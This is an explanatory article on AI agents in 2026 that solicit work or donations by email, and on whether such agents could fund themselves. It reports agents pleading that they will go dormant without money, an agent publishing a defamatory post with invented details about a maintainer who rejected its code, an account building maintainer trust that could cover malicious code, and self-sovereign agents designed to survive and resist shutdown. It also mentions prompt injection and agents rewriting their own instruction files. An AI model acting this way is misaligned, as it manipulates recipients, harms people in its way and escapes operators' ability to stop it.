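# AI agents that ask for money, and whether they point toward AI systems that fund themselves

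## The agents that began asking for money

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools such as email, a web browser or a payment account, and run in a loop so that it takes many steps toward a goal. During 2026, people at universities, in newsrooms and on software projects began to receive unsolicited emails from such agents. Many offered work for a small fee, and some requested a donation. A common reason in both kinds was that the agent needed the money to keep operating. Automated sales mail has existed for decades, but in these emails the seller claimed to be the software itself.

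One of the best-known examples is an email that Henry Shevlin received on 9 September 2026 from an agent named Pip, which said it was 12 days old. Shevlin is a philosopher at the University of Cambridge and Google DeepMind who studies, among other things, whether machines could be conscious. According to Newmoney, a Greek business news site, Pip wrote that it was looking for small paid jobs, not help, and offered to make photorealistic portraits or do web research. It also asked Shevlin who else might hire it. Pip said that it had decided on its own to write, and that it chose Shevlin because of his work on machine minds. It added that without work, it had enough resources for about two and a half more months before it would go inactive.

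Shevlin posted the message on X. iLands, the service that hosts Pip, says that a user who saw the post offered the agent a job worth $20, and that a day later another user gave it $50 to describe what existing as an AI agent is like. Even if this unconfirmed account is accurate, the money came from people who had read a well-known philosopher's post, not from the person Pip had written to. The payments are therefore a poor guide to what the email would have earned without that publicity.

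### The parties behind one email

Several companies and at least one person are involved in producing a message like Pip's. The words came from a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that responds to input with new text. The same model generates the intermediate steps, such as whom to contact and what to offer. The company that runs the model and charges for its use is the model provider. Inc. Russia, summarizing an article in the journal *Nature*, reported that iLands agents run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, among others.

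iLands is the platform: it hosts the agents and supplies their tools, accounts and credits. The operator is the person or company that sets an agent running, gives it its instructions and can stop it. For Pip that is the iLands user who created it, although the platform shares the role in part, since it writes the rules under which every agent on its service runs.

The word "token" has two meanings here. To model providers, a token is a piece of text, often shorter than a word, and they charge for each one that the model reads or writes. On iLands, a token is the platform's own credit, which an agent spends to act. Pip was short of these credits. The two are connected because somebody has to pay the model provider for what the agents use.

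A wallet is a cryptographic key or account that lets an agent receive and spend money. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) reproduced a message in which an agent said its wallet held $4.75.

When Pip "asked" for work, one company's model generated the text, and another company's software sent it under the name of a character a user had created.

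### How iLands works

PawLogic, a startup Kaixin Tang founded in 2025, launched the phone app iLands in late July 2026. Users need no programming skills to create an agent, which they give an avatar, a name, a purpose and a personality. The agent runs continuously, with some freedom to act between instructions. It can exchange notes with other agents, take on jobs for people, hire other agents for parts of a job and write emails.

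PawLogic described the platform's economics in its press release *iLands launches* (2026). Reasoning, communication and tool use all consume tokens, and an agent whose balance runs out goes dormant. A dormant agent keeps its history and holdings and can resume once it receives more tokens. The platform calls this state "Deep Rest", according to Channel 24's *ИИ-агенты начали просить у людей деньги, иногда выдавая себя за детей*. An agent's user can buy tokens for it, or the agent can earn them by selling services, though Tang told *Nature* that users still buy about 80 percent. According to PawLogic, when an agent completes a job for a human client, the client receives the finished work and the agent keeps the payment.

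An agent's past affects its later behaviour through stored records. PawLogic states that the results of earlier jobs go into the agent's memory, skills, plans and budget, while the base model stays the same. When an agent writes an email, the model presumably receives a description of the agent's character, notes on what it has tried before and its current balance. If this input shows that the balance is falling and that paid work would refill it, the model can look for customers without an explicit order. PawLogic calls scarcity "a natural constraint rather than a forced script", although the company chose to impose it.

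PawLogic also has a use for the records of what its agents do. It plans to train future models on them, and to build a system that predicts how populations of agents respond to a new price or rule. The records would include an agent's attempts to sell its services to outsiders.

The press release describes a three-week test before the launch in which agents priced their services, subcontracted tasks and lent to one another. Some formed a mutual-aid collective named Sanctuary, which pooled tokens for agents close to dormancy. When the platform then limited how much an agent could transfer in a day, the group began recording IOUs and settling them later. PawLogic presents this as unscripted social behaviour. It also shows that the company controls the tokens, since changing a rule was enough to stop the agents from moving them freely. Another agent in the test spent most of its earnings on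 studying architecture and producing drawings, earned almost nothing from the drawings and went dormant. If the company's account is right, not every agent responded to a shrinking balance by looking for income.

All of this comes from a press release promoting a product, and even the basic facts about the company have little outside support. According to the release, Tang has executive experience at the technology companies ByteDance and SenseTime. Ernie Smith concluded in Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026) that Tang appears to be a real person with a background at ByteDance. Tangermann tried to verify Tang's identity independently for *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (2026) and could not.

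### How many agents, how many emails, at what price

The founders told *Nature* that iLands had about 70,000 active agents. Mint (2026) reported that the counter on the iLands site stood above 81,000 on 25 September, the day the *Nature* article appeared. Both figures come from the company. "Active" could include an agent that sends mail every hour or one that a user made in August and forgot, so the counts are of little use for estimating how many agents were writing to strangers.

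The recipients' own counts are better evidence on that point, though each covers one inbox. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University who works on AI consciousness and welfare, first noticed the emails on 9 September, the day Pip wrote to Shevlin. He reported at least 30 in a post on X, then estimated roughly 40 over the past week for Jason Koebler's *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (2026), and told *Nature* he had received more than 50 in a single week. The figures probably differ because the count kept rising or because they cover different spans of days. Some of the messages arrived within half an hour of each other. Nearly all began by mentioning his research. A few then asked him questions, and most asked for money, either as a donation or as payment for work. He answered none of them, partly because there were so many and partly because he was unsure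 what the right response would be.

Others reported a similar pattern at a lower rate. Smith received more than a dozen emails in three days. Tangermann counted more than a dozen at the news site Futurism over six weeks, so the earliest arrived at the beginning of August, soon after the launch. Dan Goodin of Ars Technica also documented the emails. Journalists and academics who work on AI are among the people most likely to receive and publish such messages, so the known cases are weak evidence of how often agents wrote to anyone else.

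Prices clustered around $20. One agent offered Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, a portrait for that amount and wrote that the money would help it survive. Koebler's newsroom was offered a fact-check of an article for $20, and the agents that wrote to Smith asked for about $25 for research. Some of the other offers seemed unlikely to sell. One agent proposed to watch exposed surveillance cameras and describe what happened in front of them. Another offered the chance to name any street on Earth, and a third asked for a fee to explain what an AI agent is. A few messages involved no sale. One agent asked Adrian Barnett, a statistician at Queensland University of Technology, for data on research papers that might be fraudulent, and promised to keep the data to itself. Barnett declined because he could not tell where confidential material would end up.

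*I Posted on Hacker News. Two AI Agents Emailed Me*, by a software developer named Jay, reprints in full an email that shows how an agent finds a recipient. On 18 August, Jay had commented about his database product in a thread of more than a thousand comments on Hacker News, a forum for programmers. An iLands agent that signed itself Razzlo picked out the comment, read the product's website, found an email address and wrote a pitch that named the product's main competitors. It offered a research brief on them for a flat $20, delivered within 48 hours, and promised not to follow up. Jay objected that a personal approach once took the sender a few minutes of reading, which limited how many a person could send, whereas an agent can start another as soon as it finishes one. He had no complaint about the targeting.

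Razzlo's email was businesslike, but others emphasized the agent's situation. Yun, an agent whose profile picture resembles a child of perhaps eleven or twelve, wrote to Futurism that it had spent two weeks trying to earn its first $20 from outside the platform and that its service listing had drawn no orders in 26 days. "I run on an internal token budget that drains with every action," Yun wrote, which accurately describes the platform's design. The sales record is Yun's own account, but it fits a theme Koebler noticed across the emails, that the agents were making no money. One email had a subject line offering journalists a story about agents that sell to a market where almost nobody buys.

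### What the company replied

Tang apologised to Sebo on X. "Our review found no platform directive or human orchestration behind these emails," he wrote, but he added that the burden on recipients was real. The company introduced an unsubscribe option and said it was considering limits on sending rates, controls to stop further contact, and deduplication, which would prevent many agents from writing to the same person. Koebler confirmed that the emails now carried an unsubscribe link, which works for a single message or for all mail from iLands.

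The link is the only part of the reply that an outsider has checked. PawLogic reviewed its own platform, and its finding remains unverified. The company says only that it chose neither the recipients nor the wording, which can be true even though it supplied the email tool, the shrinking balance and the rule that earnings refill it. Channel 24 makes this point by comparing the agents with human freelancers, who can weigh up what they need and turn a job down, while the agents work within incentives that others built. The purpose that each user writes for an agent could also push it towards asking for money.

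One person could also receive this much mail without any central plan. Many agents running on a few similar models, with similar budgets and the same search tools, could each pick the same philosopher of AI consciousness as a promising reader. The company was still considering deduplication in mid-September, which suggests that little had prevented this before then.

Lijin Chen, a co-founder, told *Nature* that the founders had not expected agents to look for research partners, and that she knew of no such partnership that had formed. She listed several layers of protection, including model providers' built-in safeguards, spam filters and the platform's own rules. She also acknowledged that iLands could not guarantee that an agent would never behave maliciously, especially when users try to make it do so.

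### Requests from outside iLands

The best-documented earlier case comes from open-source software, where volunteers maintain code that companies rely on. Outsiders propose changes by opening pull requests, which maintainers can accept ("merge") or reject. *AI Agent Lands PRs in Major OSS Projects*, Sarah Gooding's report for the security company Socket, describes an account named Kai Gritun on the code-hosting site GitHub. Within two weeks of its creation, the account had opened 103 pull requests in 95 code repositories, and maintainers had merged several, including some in widely used projects such as Nx.

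Kai Gritun then wrote to maintainers, including Nolan Lawson, who maintains the PouchDB database and works for Socket. In its email to Lawson, it introduced itself as an autonomous AI agent and cited its merged contributions as credentials, according to CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026). Its GitHub account did not disclose that it was an AI agent. The messages promoted paid services, so the free contributions also served as advertising.

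Socket worried less about the fee than about the reputation the agent was building. A maintainer who has accepted several good changes from an account tends to check the next one less closely, and an attacker could use that trust to slip harmful code into software that thousands of other programs depend on. Even if Kai Gritun's contributions were harmless, it was worrying how quickly an agent could build such a reputation.

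In the summer of 2026, an agent asked Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher whose work joins AI and philanthropy, to help finance its continued existence. The New York Times reported the case in an article that also appeared in Spanish as Infobae's *¿Estudias la conciencia en la IA?* (2026). The agent said it chose Ord because he had thought carefully about "AI welfare economics", and closed by saying of its finances, "The numbers are what they are. I wanted you to see them." The English wording is from Tom's Guide's *This isn’t a Turing test scenario*. Unlike Pip and Kai Gritun, which had something to sell, this agent, on the published account, appealed only to its need.

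Some agents wrote to researchers without mentioning money. One that signed itself Isabella Cognita suggested to Cameron Berg, who studies whether AI systems could be conscious, that its perspective might be useful to his research. Shevlin had received a similar letter in February, seven months before Pip's, from an agent that presented itself as a version of Anthropic's Claude with a memory that lasted between sessions. It wanted to discuss his papers. Futurism's *Philosopher Studying AI Consciousness Startled When AI Agent Emails Him* cautioned that a person could have prompted the entire email, a doubt that applies to most of these messages.

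In a post on 5 November, reproduced in NDTV's *Why Google, Other Tech Giants Are Taking AI 'Feelings' Seriously* (2026), Shevlin wrote that over the past year agents had begun to email him "on their own initiative", some about consciousness and others looking for work. He wrote that his colleagues in AI were unfazed while the public was amazed, and he sided with the public. The post covers the year as a whole and reports no requests for money beyond those of the summer and September.

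In February, participants in an online discussion of Kai Gritun had already disagreed about what such requests mean. A free-software developer who posts as cwebber found it especially alarming that the agent was asking for money, because agents that "start funding themselves" would be worrying. Another participant, aeva, thought the agent was more likely funding a human who would rather not work. cwebber agreed that this was almost certainly true for now, but doubted it would stay true.

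The iLands emails raise the same question more directly because the agents themselves give their running costs as the reason for asking. An agent would be self-funding if its own income covered the full cost of running it, with no subsidy from a person or a platform. The $70 Pip reportedly received cannot show whether requests like Pip's come from systems moving toward that point until it is clear who controlled the money after it arrived.

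## Earning for an operator and acquiring resources for itself

The user who created Pip, the company that hosts it, or the software itself could have controlled the $70 that Pip reportedly received. The program gained resources of its own only if the software controlled the money. If the user or the company did, Pip's email was an unusual way for people to make money with a computer program.

An agent earns for an operator when it brings in money that a person or company controls and can withdraw. It acquires resources for itself when it obtains money or computing power that it controls and uses to keep itself running or pursue its own aims. Controlling money means being able to spend it and keep others from spending it, regardless of who legally owns it. The agent does not have to be conscious, so a program that holds the only key to a wallet and spends the money on servers to keep itself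 running acquires resources for itself, even if someone originally told it to do so.

An agent is self-funding if its income covers its costs, whether it earns for an operator or acquires resources for itself. Suppose a trading bot costs $100 a month to run and makes $300, and its owner withdraws the difference. The bot is self-funding and earns for its owner. Another agent might hold the only key to a wallet that receives $10 a month in donations, while a sympathiser pays the other $90 of its server bill. That agent acquires resources for itself but is far from self-funding.

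An agent can be called autonomous and still earn only for its operator. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security problems in agents that handle money, defines an autonomous financial agent as one that holds funds or payment credentials, plans and executes transactions, deals with outside systems and needs no human approval for each transaction. The definition doesn't specify whose money it is, so a bank could run such an agent entirely for its shareholders. The survey's scale of autonomy runs from agents that only give advice to agents that manage a whole portfolio, and people set the goals and limits even at the highest level.

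### Five questions

Five questions help to separate the two notions in practice.

1. Who set the goal of earning? An operator may order the agent to make money, or a platform may make earning a condition of staying active. A model might also turn to earning by itself because money would help with some other task.
2. Who controls the money? Mao and colleagues use "wallet" for several arrangements, and the answer differs between them. A cryptographic wallet obeys anyone who has its key, so it matters whether a person kept a copy. In a custodial account, a company holds the funds and can freeze them. A delegated credential, such as permission to charge a card, lets the agent spend money that still belongs to the cardholder, who can cancel the permission.
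3. Who gets the surplus, meaning whatever is left after the agent's running costs? The owner may withdraw it, or it may stay in the wallet for the agent to spend later.
4. Who can stop the agent? The operator, the platform, the model provider and the company that rents out the server may each be able to do so alone.
5. What happens to the agent if the operator disappears? It may halt at once, run until a prepaid balance is gone, or continue for as long as it has income.

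An ordinary commercial bot earns money for its operator. For example, a copywriter who uses an agent to sell product descriptions chooses the goal, holds the account, keeps the profit and can switch the agent off. The agent also stops soon after she stops paying for it.

The other extreme is a self-sovereign agent, which Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe in *Self-Sovereign Agent* as an AI system that acquires the resources it needs to keep operating, has no fixed human sponsor, and can't easily be shut down by any single party. They accept that no complete example exists yet, and that today's agents typically run on computing and tools that a human operator supplies. They assume that the developer gives even this imagined agent a lasting objective, such as survival or steady revenue, and that the agent changes only its methods. Such an agent could control its money and outlive its developer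 while still pursuing the objective the developer gave it.

### Three wallet arrangements

Qu and colleagues describe three ways to divide money between a developer and an agent that has copied itself. The same arrangements would work for a single agent.

In the shared arrangement, all the copies pay into and draw on one wallet that the developer set up. The developer can take the profits directly and can limit what the copies can do by withdrawing the money they need.

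In the taxed arrangement, each copy has a private wallet for its own costs and a second wallet that it shares with the developer. Once the private balance passes a threshold, the copy transfers a fraction of the excess, set by the tax rate, to the shared wallet. With a threshold of $100 and a rate of 50 percent, a copy holding $160 would pay the developer $30 and keep $130. The paper specifies neither the threshold nor the rate, so the developer's share of the excess could be anything from almost nothing to all of it, which would leave the copy only its working capital.

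In the independent arrangement, each copy controls its own wallet and keeps all its revenue. The developer gives up the income and the power to interfere.

Qu and colleagues expect the shared and taxed wallets to appear first because they pay the developer. Most people who build an agent to make money want to receive the money, whereas an independent wallet mainly protects the agent from outsiders. The argument seems sound, though it is based on incentives and not on a count of agents in use.

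The paper also gives two reasons why developers might give up some control over their agents. First, platforms suspend accounts and change their rules, so an agent that depends less on any one platform may earn more reliably. Second, some people may release independent agents as experiments, in the spirit of early projects such as Bitcoin. The first reason is weaker because a developer can make an agent less dependent on platforms and still take a share of its earnings, so only the experimenters have a motive to give up the money.

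An agent with a taxed wallet could still end up under nobody's control. If the developer died and nobody else had the key to the wallet that receives the tax, the payments would accumulate there while the agent kept paying its bills from its private wallet. A shared wallet would also keep supporting the copies that use it, as long as their income covered their costs. In both cases, the developer would have chosen the arrangement for profit, without deciding to release an agent from human control.

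### Truth Terminal

The best-known AI system said to have money of its own is Truth Terminal, a chatbot account on X. Andy Ayrey, a researcher and artist, built it by training an open model, Llama 70B, on his conversations with Anthropic's Claude. According to Blake Dodge's (2025) profile of Ayrey for Pirate Wires, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen began negotiating with the bot within a week of its debut in July 2024. The bot wrote that it needed funds for a new processor, "AI tunings" and "financial security", and Andreessen offered it $50,000 in bitcoin. International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding* reported that Ayrey confirmed the money had arrived.

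Much larger sums followed in October. An unknown person created a cryptocurrency, GOAT, based on a mock religion in the bot's posts, and people who hoped to profit from the attention those posts drew sent coins to the bot's wallet. The bot had not traded for the coins or sold anything to get them. The philosopher Seth Lazar (2024), in *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent*, calculated that its roughly 1.93 million GOAT were worth a million dollars when the price reached 52 cents.

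In a post relayed by ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder*, Ayrey wrote that he managed Truth Terminal's cryptocurrency wallet and would transfer it to a trust or similar entity. This contradicts Qu and colleagues, who describe Truth Terminal as an autonomous chatbot that manages its own wallet. Lazar noted that people kept trying to trick the bot into sending them money, which was pointless because it could "only act through Ayrey".

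Ayrey also influenced what the bot published. He wrote that the bot had composed all its own posts, but Lazar reports that Ayrey filtered out racist output and selected which posts it replied to. In CIP's interview *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, which calls him the "human operator", Ayrey said he picked among the possible continuations the model produced and steered toward the novel ones. He also said he was unsure whether the agent was in the model, in its ideas, or in the bot he was helping to run.

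Accounts of how the wallet was created support the same conclusion, but they are weaker evidence. A sceptic writing on the blog amistrongeryet presumed that Ayrey had created it, because the program could post on X but had no way to open an account elsewhere. According to MDZ's *Un meme, una inteligencia artificial millonaria y la nueva religión de internet*, the bot made up an address when Andreessen asked where to send the bitcoin, and Ayrey supplied a real wallet before the money was lost. In the same account, the bot spent its first $1,000 paying Ayrey for access to an image generator. Neither detail has independent confirmation.

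The answers to the five questions are mixed for Truth Terminal. By Ayrey's account, nobody told it to raise money, so the goal came from the model's own output, shaped by his training data. He controlled the funds and could stop the bot. The surplus was meant to benefit the bot, although Ayrey separately held 1.25 million GOAT that others had given him, worth more than $800,000 in late October 2024. If he had disappeared that autumn, the bot could not have spent any of the funds.

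Dodge reports that in January 2025 Ayrey set up a foundation through which the bot can enter into contracts with the help of human custodians. According to CryptoRank, the foundation can also hire staff and buy processors, and a review had found Ayrey legally responsible for the wallet. The foundation makes the bot less dependent on Ayrey, since other people could take over if he left, but people still make the payments. Jakobson's *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI's Future* reports that Ayrey also privately sold the bot's holdings of another coin, Fartcoin, on condition that the tokens be "held responsibly".

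Truth Terminal is in a similar position to a pet whose owner has left money for its care. The trustee is supposed to spend the money on the pet, but the pet cannot make him do so. Dodge reports that the bot has repeatedly offered Ayrey all its coins, but the offer had little practical effect because he already controlled them.

### An agent on iLands

iLands agents look closer to acquiring resources for themselves, because their earnings buy the tokens they need to act. Ernie Smith drew that conclusion in Tedium, writing that the agents "are not trying to make money for their creators" and are working to keep their own tokens paid for. Smith asked the company's founder for comment and received none.

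He may well be right about the individual users. PawLogic says that the agent keeps what a client pays, so by the company's account the user who created the agent does not collect the income. But the agent keeps it as credit with PawLogic. If the system works as described, PawLogic receives the client's $20 and owes some computing in return, roughly as it does when a user buys $20 in tokens. The credit resembles the scrip that nineteenth-century mining companies sometimes paid workers. Miners could choose what to buy with it, but only the company store accepted it and the company set its value.

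An iLands agent has similarly limited freedom, because it chooses how to spend its tokens but PawLogic can change what they buy. The user and the company share responsibility for the agent's goal, since the user chose its purpose and the company wrote the rule that makes earning useful.

If the user loses interest, the agent can keep running as long as clients pay, though few agents are likely to manage that while users still buy most of the tokens. If PawLogic shuts down, the tokens become useless and every agent stops, however much it has earned.

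### A vending machine, a dead man's agent and a fraudster

Real cases come with disputed facts. Three imaginary ones make it possible to fix the facts and see which of them matter.

In the first case, a vending machine sells drinks and automatically pays its electricity bill from the sales revenue. The rest goes to its owner. In the second, a man who lives alone sets up an agent that searches the news each morning and emails him a summary. He dies, nobody knows about the agent, and his card keeps paying for it. In the third, a fraudster has a bot write to strangers that it will cease to exist unless someone sends $50, and the donations go to a wallet whose key only he holds.

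| | Vending machine | Dead man's agent | Fraudster's bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the goal of earning? | The owner | Nobody: it does not earn | The fraudster |
| Who controls the money? | The owner | The estate, through the bank | The fraudster |
| Who gets the surplus? | The owner | There is none | The fraudster |
| Who can stop it? | The owner, or anyone who unplugs it | The bank, the host or an executor who finds the charge | The fraudster or the host |
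| What if the operator disappears? | It runs until it is empty or breaks | He has, and it runs until the card fails | It runs until a bill goes unpaid |

A vending machine works for its owner, even though its income keeps it running. The same would be true of a more capable machine that reordered its own stock and set its own prices, because the owner could still collect the cash and unplug it.

The dead man's agent has acquired nothing for itself, though it looks independent because it has no living operator. His estate still pays to run it, without the knowledge of anyone managing the estate. The agent is fairly easy to find, since an executor who reads the bank statements will see the charge and cancel it.

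Now suppose the agent also sold its summaries to a few subscribers, whose payments went into the same account and covered its costs. The money would still belong to the estate, and the bank could still block it. But the account would no longer shrink, so the heirs would have less reason to look into it. An agent can therefore become harder to notice by covering its costs, even when it controls no money.

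A fraudster's bot sends the same kind of message as an agent that will go dormant without tokens, so the recipient can't tell from the text who controls the wallet. If the wallet is on a public blockchain, anyone can see its payments, but not whether a program, a person or both hold the key. To find out who benefits, an investigator would have to follow the money until it reached an account in somebody's name or paid a bill.

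### Whether spending on its own upkeep makes an agent act for itself

People who describe the iLands agents as working for themselves usually point to how the agents spend their money. On this view, an agent that spends its income on its own running costs is acting for itself.

Qu and colleagues make a reasonable case that an agent able to earn money and spend it on computing can keep running without depending closely on any one user. Once income pays for its computing, the agent's continued existence depends on what it does.

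The effect would be stronger across a large population of agents. Suppose a thousand agents try different ways of raising money, and those that run out go dormant. After a few months, most of the agents still active would be those whose behaviour brings in money, whether they write good research briefs or moving pleas. The agents would then seem to be trying to stay alive, even if no one intended this and none of them cared whether it survived.

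An agent that pays for its computing out of its earnings may still be earning for an operator, as a firm's equipment does. A taxi's fares pay for its fuel, and a taxi that loses money for long enough goes off the road, but it still earns for its owner, who can sell it tomorrow and keep the proceeds. Profits left in a business for years still belong to its owner. Spending on upkeep therefore doesn't distinguish an agent that earns for an operator from one that acquires resources for itself, because both have to pay for computing.

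A better test is whether a person could take the money for something else. The vending machine's owner could. Ayrey could have moved Truth Terminal's coins, and he did sell some. PawLogic could presumably cancel an agent's tokens. In each case the spending on the agent continues because a person or company allows it. If an agent had a truly independent wallet, no one else could take the money, and it would be fair to say that the agent had resources of its own.

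An independent wallet also wouldn't show that the agent has aims of its own. The self-sovereign agents that Qu and colleagues imagine pursue survival because a developer chose that objective. For most practical purposes, though, an agent whose goal nobody can revise seems to pose the same problem whether a developer chose the goal or it emerged in training.

Self-funding is still relevant to safety when the operator has full control of the money, because an agent that pays its own bills can keep running after the operator forgets about it. Somebody then has to notice that it is running and act to stop it. If the operator were paying the bills, the agent would stop when the payments did.

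### Who can call the agent off

The distinction matters most when an agent does harm. If the agent earns for an operator, someone can demand a refund from that person or company, sue them, or obtain an order to shut the agent down, and the operator is able to comply. The iLands emails are a mild example, since recipients could complain to a company and it responded. Courts have also been willing to consider claims against the people behind the software. Qu and colleagues cite a federal judge in Florida who in 2025 allowed a product liability suit to proceed against a chatbot's developers after a teenager's suicide.

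If an agent has its own resources, there may be nobody to receive the order. Its developer might be dead, unknown or unable to stop it. Qu and colleagues add that an agent that has copied and modified itself for long enough may behave so differently from the original that a court would struggle to trace the harm to any designer.

Lazar wrote in 2024 that the law treats an agent as software that its deployer operates, but that if an agent could run for years on its own resources, there might be grounds for treating it as a separate entity, at least legally. He asked whether it should be possible to sue such an agent for defamation.

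Qu and colleagues consider a limited legal personality, similar to a company's, under which the agent could face lawsuits and fines and have to carry insurance. They warn that people would release agents to shift blame onto them. They prefer to allow the agent's funds to be frozen or seized while still holding liable those who materially enable the agent or benefit from it.

That proposal is least effective in the cases that most need it, where an agent keeps its money in a cryptographic wallet. Seizing funds requires someone who can hand them over, such as a bank or a cryptocurrency exchange, and the same paper stresses that nobody can disable such a wallet at the level of the protocol. A court would probably have to act on the companies that sell the agent computing.

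Some developers present the absence of a human as a selling point. In February 2026 Sigil Wen announced what he called the first AI to fund its own existence, improve itself and replicate without human intervention. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replied that putting more distance between AI systems and human intervention was bad for the world, according to Cryptoast's *Un agent IA autonome qui « finance sa propre existence » avec x402 ?*. He also said that the project's claim to sovereignty conflicted with its reliance on models run by centralised companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. That reliance is reassuring for anyone worried about an agent that cannot be called off, because those companies can refuse to serve it.

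If the public believes that an agent acts for itself when a company controls its money, the company escapes responsibility for a system it designed and could change. A regulator that assumes every agent has an operator may spend months looking for one that doesn't exist while the agent keeps running.

When an operator is anonymous, outsiders may be unable to tell whether an agent is earning for that operator or acquiring resources for itself. A maintainer who received Kai Gritun's offer of paid services could not tell whether a person was running the account, and in either case had nobody to complain to. But a hidden operator can still be arrested, lose interest, or get scared by the publicity and switch the agent off.

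## How independently deployed agents act

Pip told Shevlin that it had decided on its own to write to him. People use the word "autonomous" for three kinds of independence, so Pip's claim could be true for one kind but not another.

An agent chooses its goal if no person or company gave it one. It chooses the steps if it works out how to reach a goal, including whom to contact and what to offer. It acts without approval if nobody checks each action before it takes effect.

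A simple program that posts the same advertisement every four hours acts without approval, although it chooses nothing. A coding assistant may plan a whole repair and still wait for its user to accept each edit. If somebody tells an agent to make money and then ignores it for a week, the agent chooses its steps and acts without approval, but the person chose the goal.

It can be hard to tell whether an agent has chosen a goal or only a step toward one it was given. An agent instructed to keep its balance above zero may decide to find customers, then to approach philosophers, then to mention how little money it has left. Each decision sets a smaller goal, but it makes sense to count them all as steps because they serve the original instruction. An agent would fully choose its own goal only if it adopted an aim that served none of its instructions.

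Researchers often grade agents' autonomy on a single scale that leaves out who set the goal. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) has five levels, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. At higher levels, the agent chooses more of the steps and needs less approval. At level 2, the user and agent plan and carry out the work together, and the user can take over at any time. At level 4, the agent involves the user only when it fails, reaches a risky point or needs permission. At level 5, the agent plans and does everything, while the user can read its activity logs or press an emergency off switch.

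*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses this scale to grade 30 prominent products. It defines autonomy as automation without a human in the loop, not independent volition. To be included, an agent had to be able to pursue high-level objectives, and the index gives "make money" as an example.

### Who is behind a message

A solicitation email is most useful as evidence that an agent chose its own steps. Razzlo's pitch to Jay named his competitors, so either a person or software had researched his product. If software did the research, it also chose whom to contact and what to offer.

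The email is weaker evidence about approval. The agents that wrote to Sebo belonged to different users, and each user could have approved a single email, even though one person is unlikely to have checked them all. An email shows almost nothing about the goal, because a model given a description of an independent, resourceful character will readily write that it acted on its own initiative.

A person can be behind such an email in several ways. Someone can write it and sign it with an agent's name. Someone can tell an agent to contact ten philosophers and ask for work, and leave the wording to the model. Or someone can set up a persona and incentives that make the email likely, without ever mentioning email. A user who gives an iLands agent an enterprising personality and a small balance has done the third, and so has PawLogic, even if its claim that nobody orchestrated the emails is true.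 Similarly, a sales manager's commission-only pay scheme explains why her staff make cold calls, even if she never ordered any particular call.

Other people can also influence an agent, often without its operator's knowledge. Lewis (2026) points out in *Autoreflection* that agents follow editable instructions from their users, from attackers and from earlier runs of the same agent. Attackers use prompt injection, hiding commands in a web page or message that the agent will read. Earlier runs can influence an agent through its saved files. OpenClaw, a free program for running agents on one's own computer, keeps the agent's personality in a text file called SOUL.md and its history in another file. The agent reads these files each time it starts and can usually rewrite them, so within months it may be following a different personality from the one its owner wrote.

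An agent's own account doesn't establish how independently it acted. Lewis describes an agent called Tom, which lost its permission to edit Wikipedia and then complained on its blog that editors kept asking whether a human was behind it. Tom insisted that it had chosen and written the articles itself. That may be true, but the model could have produced the same claim if a user had given it a list of topics.

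To find out who was responsible, an investigator would need the agent's instruction files with their edit history, the messages its user sent, and a log of what the model received before it wrote the email. The operator, the platform and the model provider each hold some of these records, but the recipient has only the email.

### MJ Rathbun

In one case, part of that record became public. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python charting library downloaded about 130 million times a month. Its maintainers accept new code only if a human involved can show that they understand it. In February 2026, an account called crabby-rathbun, which signed itself MJ Rathbun, submitted a request to add a small performance improvement. It was responding to a task labelled as suitable for newcomers (Willison, 2026). Shambaugh closed the request.

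The agent then looked through Shambaugh's past contributions and published a blog post of about 1,100 words that accused him of prejudice and of protecting his "little fiefdom". Shambaugh recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the post presented invented details as fact and speculated that he felt threatened. The agent later apologised and kept submitting code to other projects.

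The agent introduced itself online as a scientific coder whose mission was "to bootstrap my existence by creating value through code". On its own, that description could suggest that the agent was trying to support itself.

At first nobody knew who ran the agent. With help from a reader, Robert Lehmann, Shambaugh collected the account's GitHub activity and found that the agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning. The attack appeared 8 hours into these 59 hours. Shambaugh took the pattern as good evidence that the agent was running by itself at the time, since a person would have slept. As he acknowledged, the operator could still have directed the attack, because typing an instruction takes only a minute.

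About a week after the attack, the operator came forward anonymously. According to Shambaugh's account of the operator's statement, the agent ran on OpenClaw, in a virtual machine with its own accounts, and the operator switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything it did. The operator called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The operator told the agent to find and fix bugs in science-related projects, submit the fixes, schedule its own routine checks and blog often about its work.

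After that, by this account, the operator supervised the agent only through replies of five to ten words. The operator asked what code the agent had fixed, or whether there were blog updates. When the agent reported a comment on its work, the operator usually answered, "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and said they responded to the criticism that followed only by telling the agent to act more professionally. The operator left the agent running for six days after the attack and didn't explain why.

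The operator also released the agent's SOUL.md, which described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, not be intimidated by humans or AI, champion free speech, not leak private information, and not be an asshole. The file contained no instruction to attack anyone, none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training, and no mention of money. Its closest reference to the agent's existence was a remark that the agent persisted between sessions through its files. The line about bootstrapping its existence must have come from somewhere else, possibly from the model's own elaboration of its role.

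It is also unclear who wrote the file. Some lines have spelling mistakes that suggest a human wrote them, and others resemble AI prose. OpenClaw's default version includes an invitation for the agent to revise it, and the operator did not know when the lines about standing firm and free speech had appeared.

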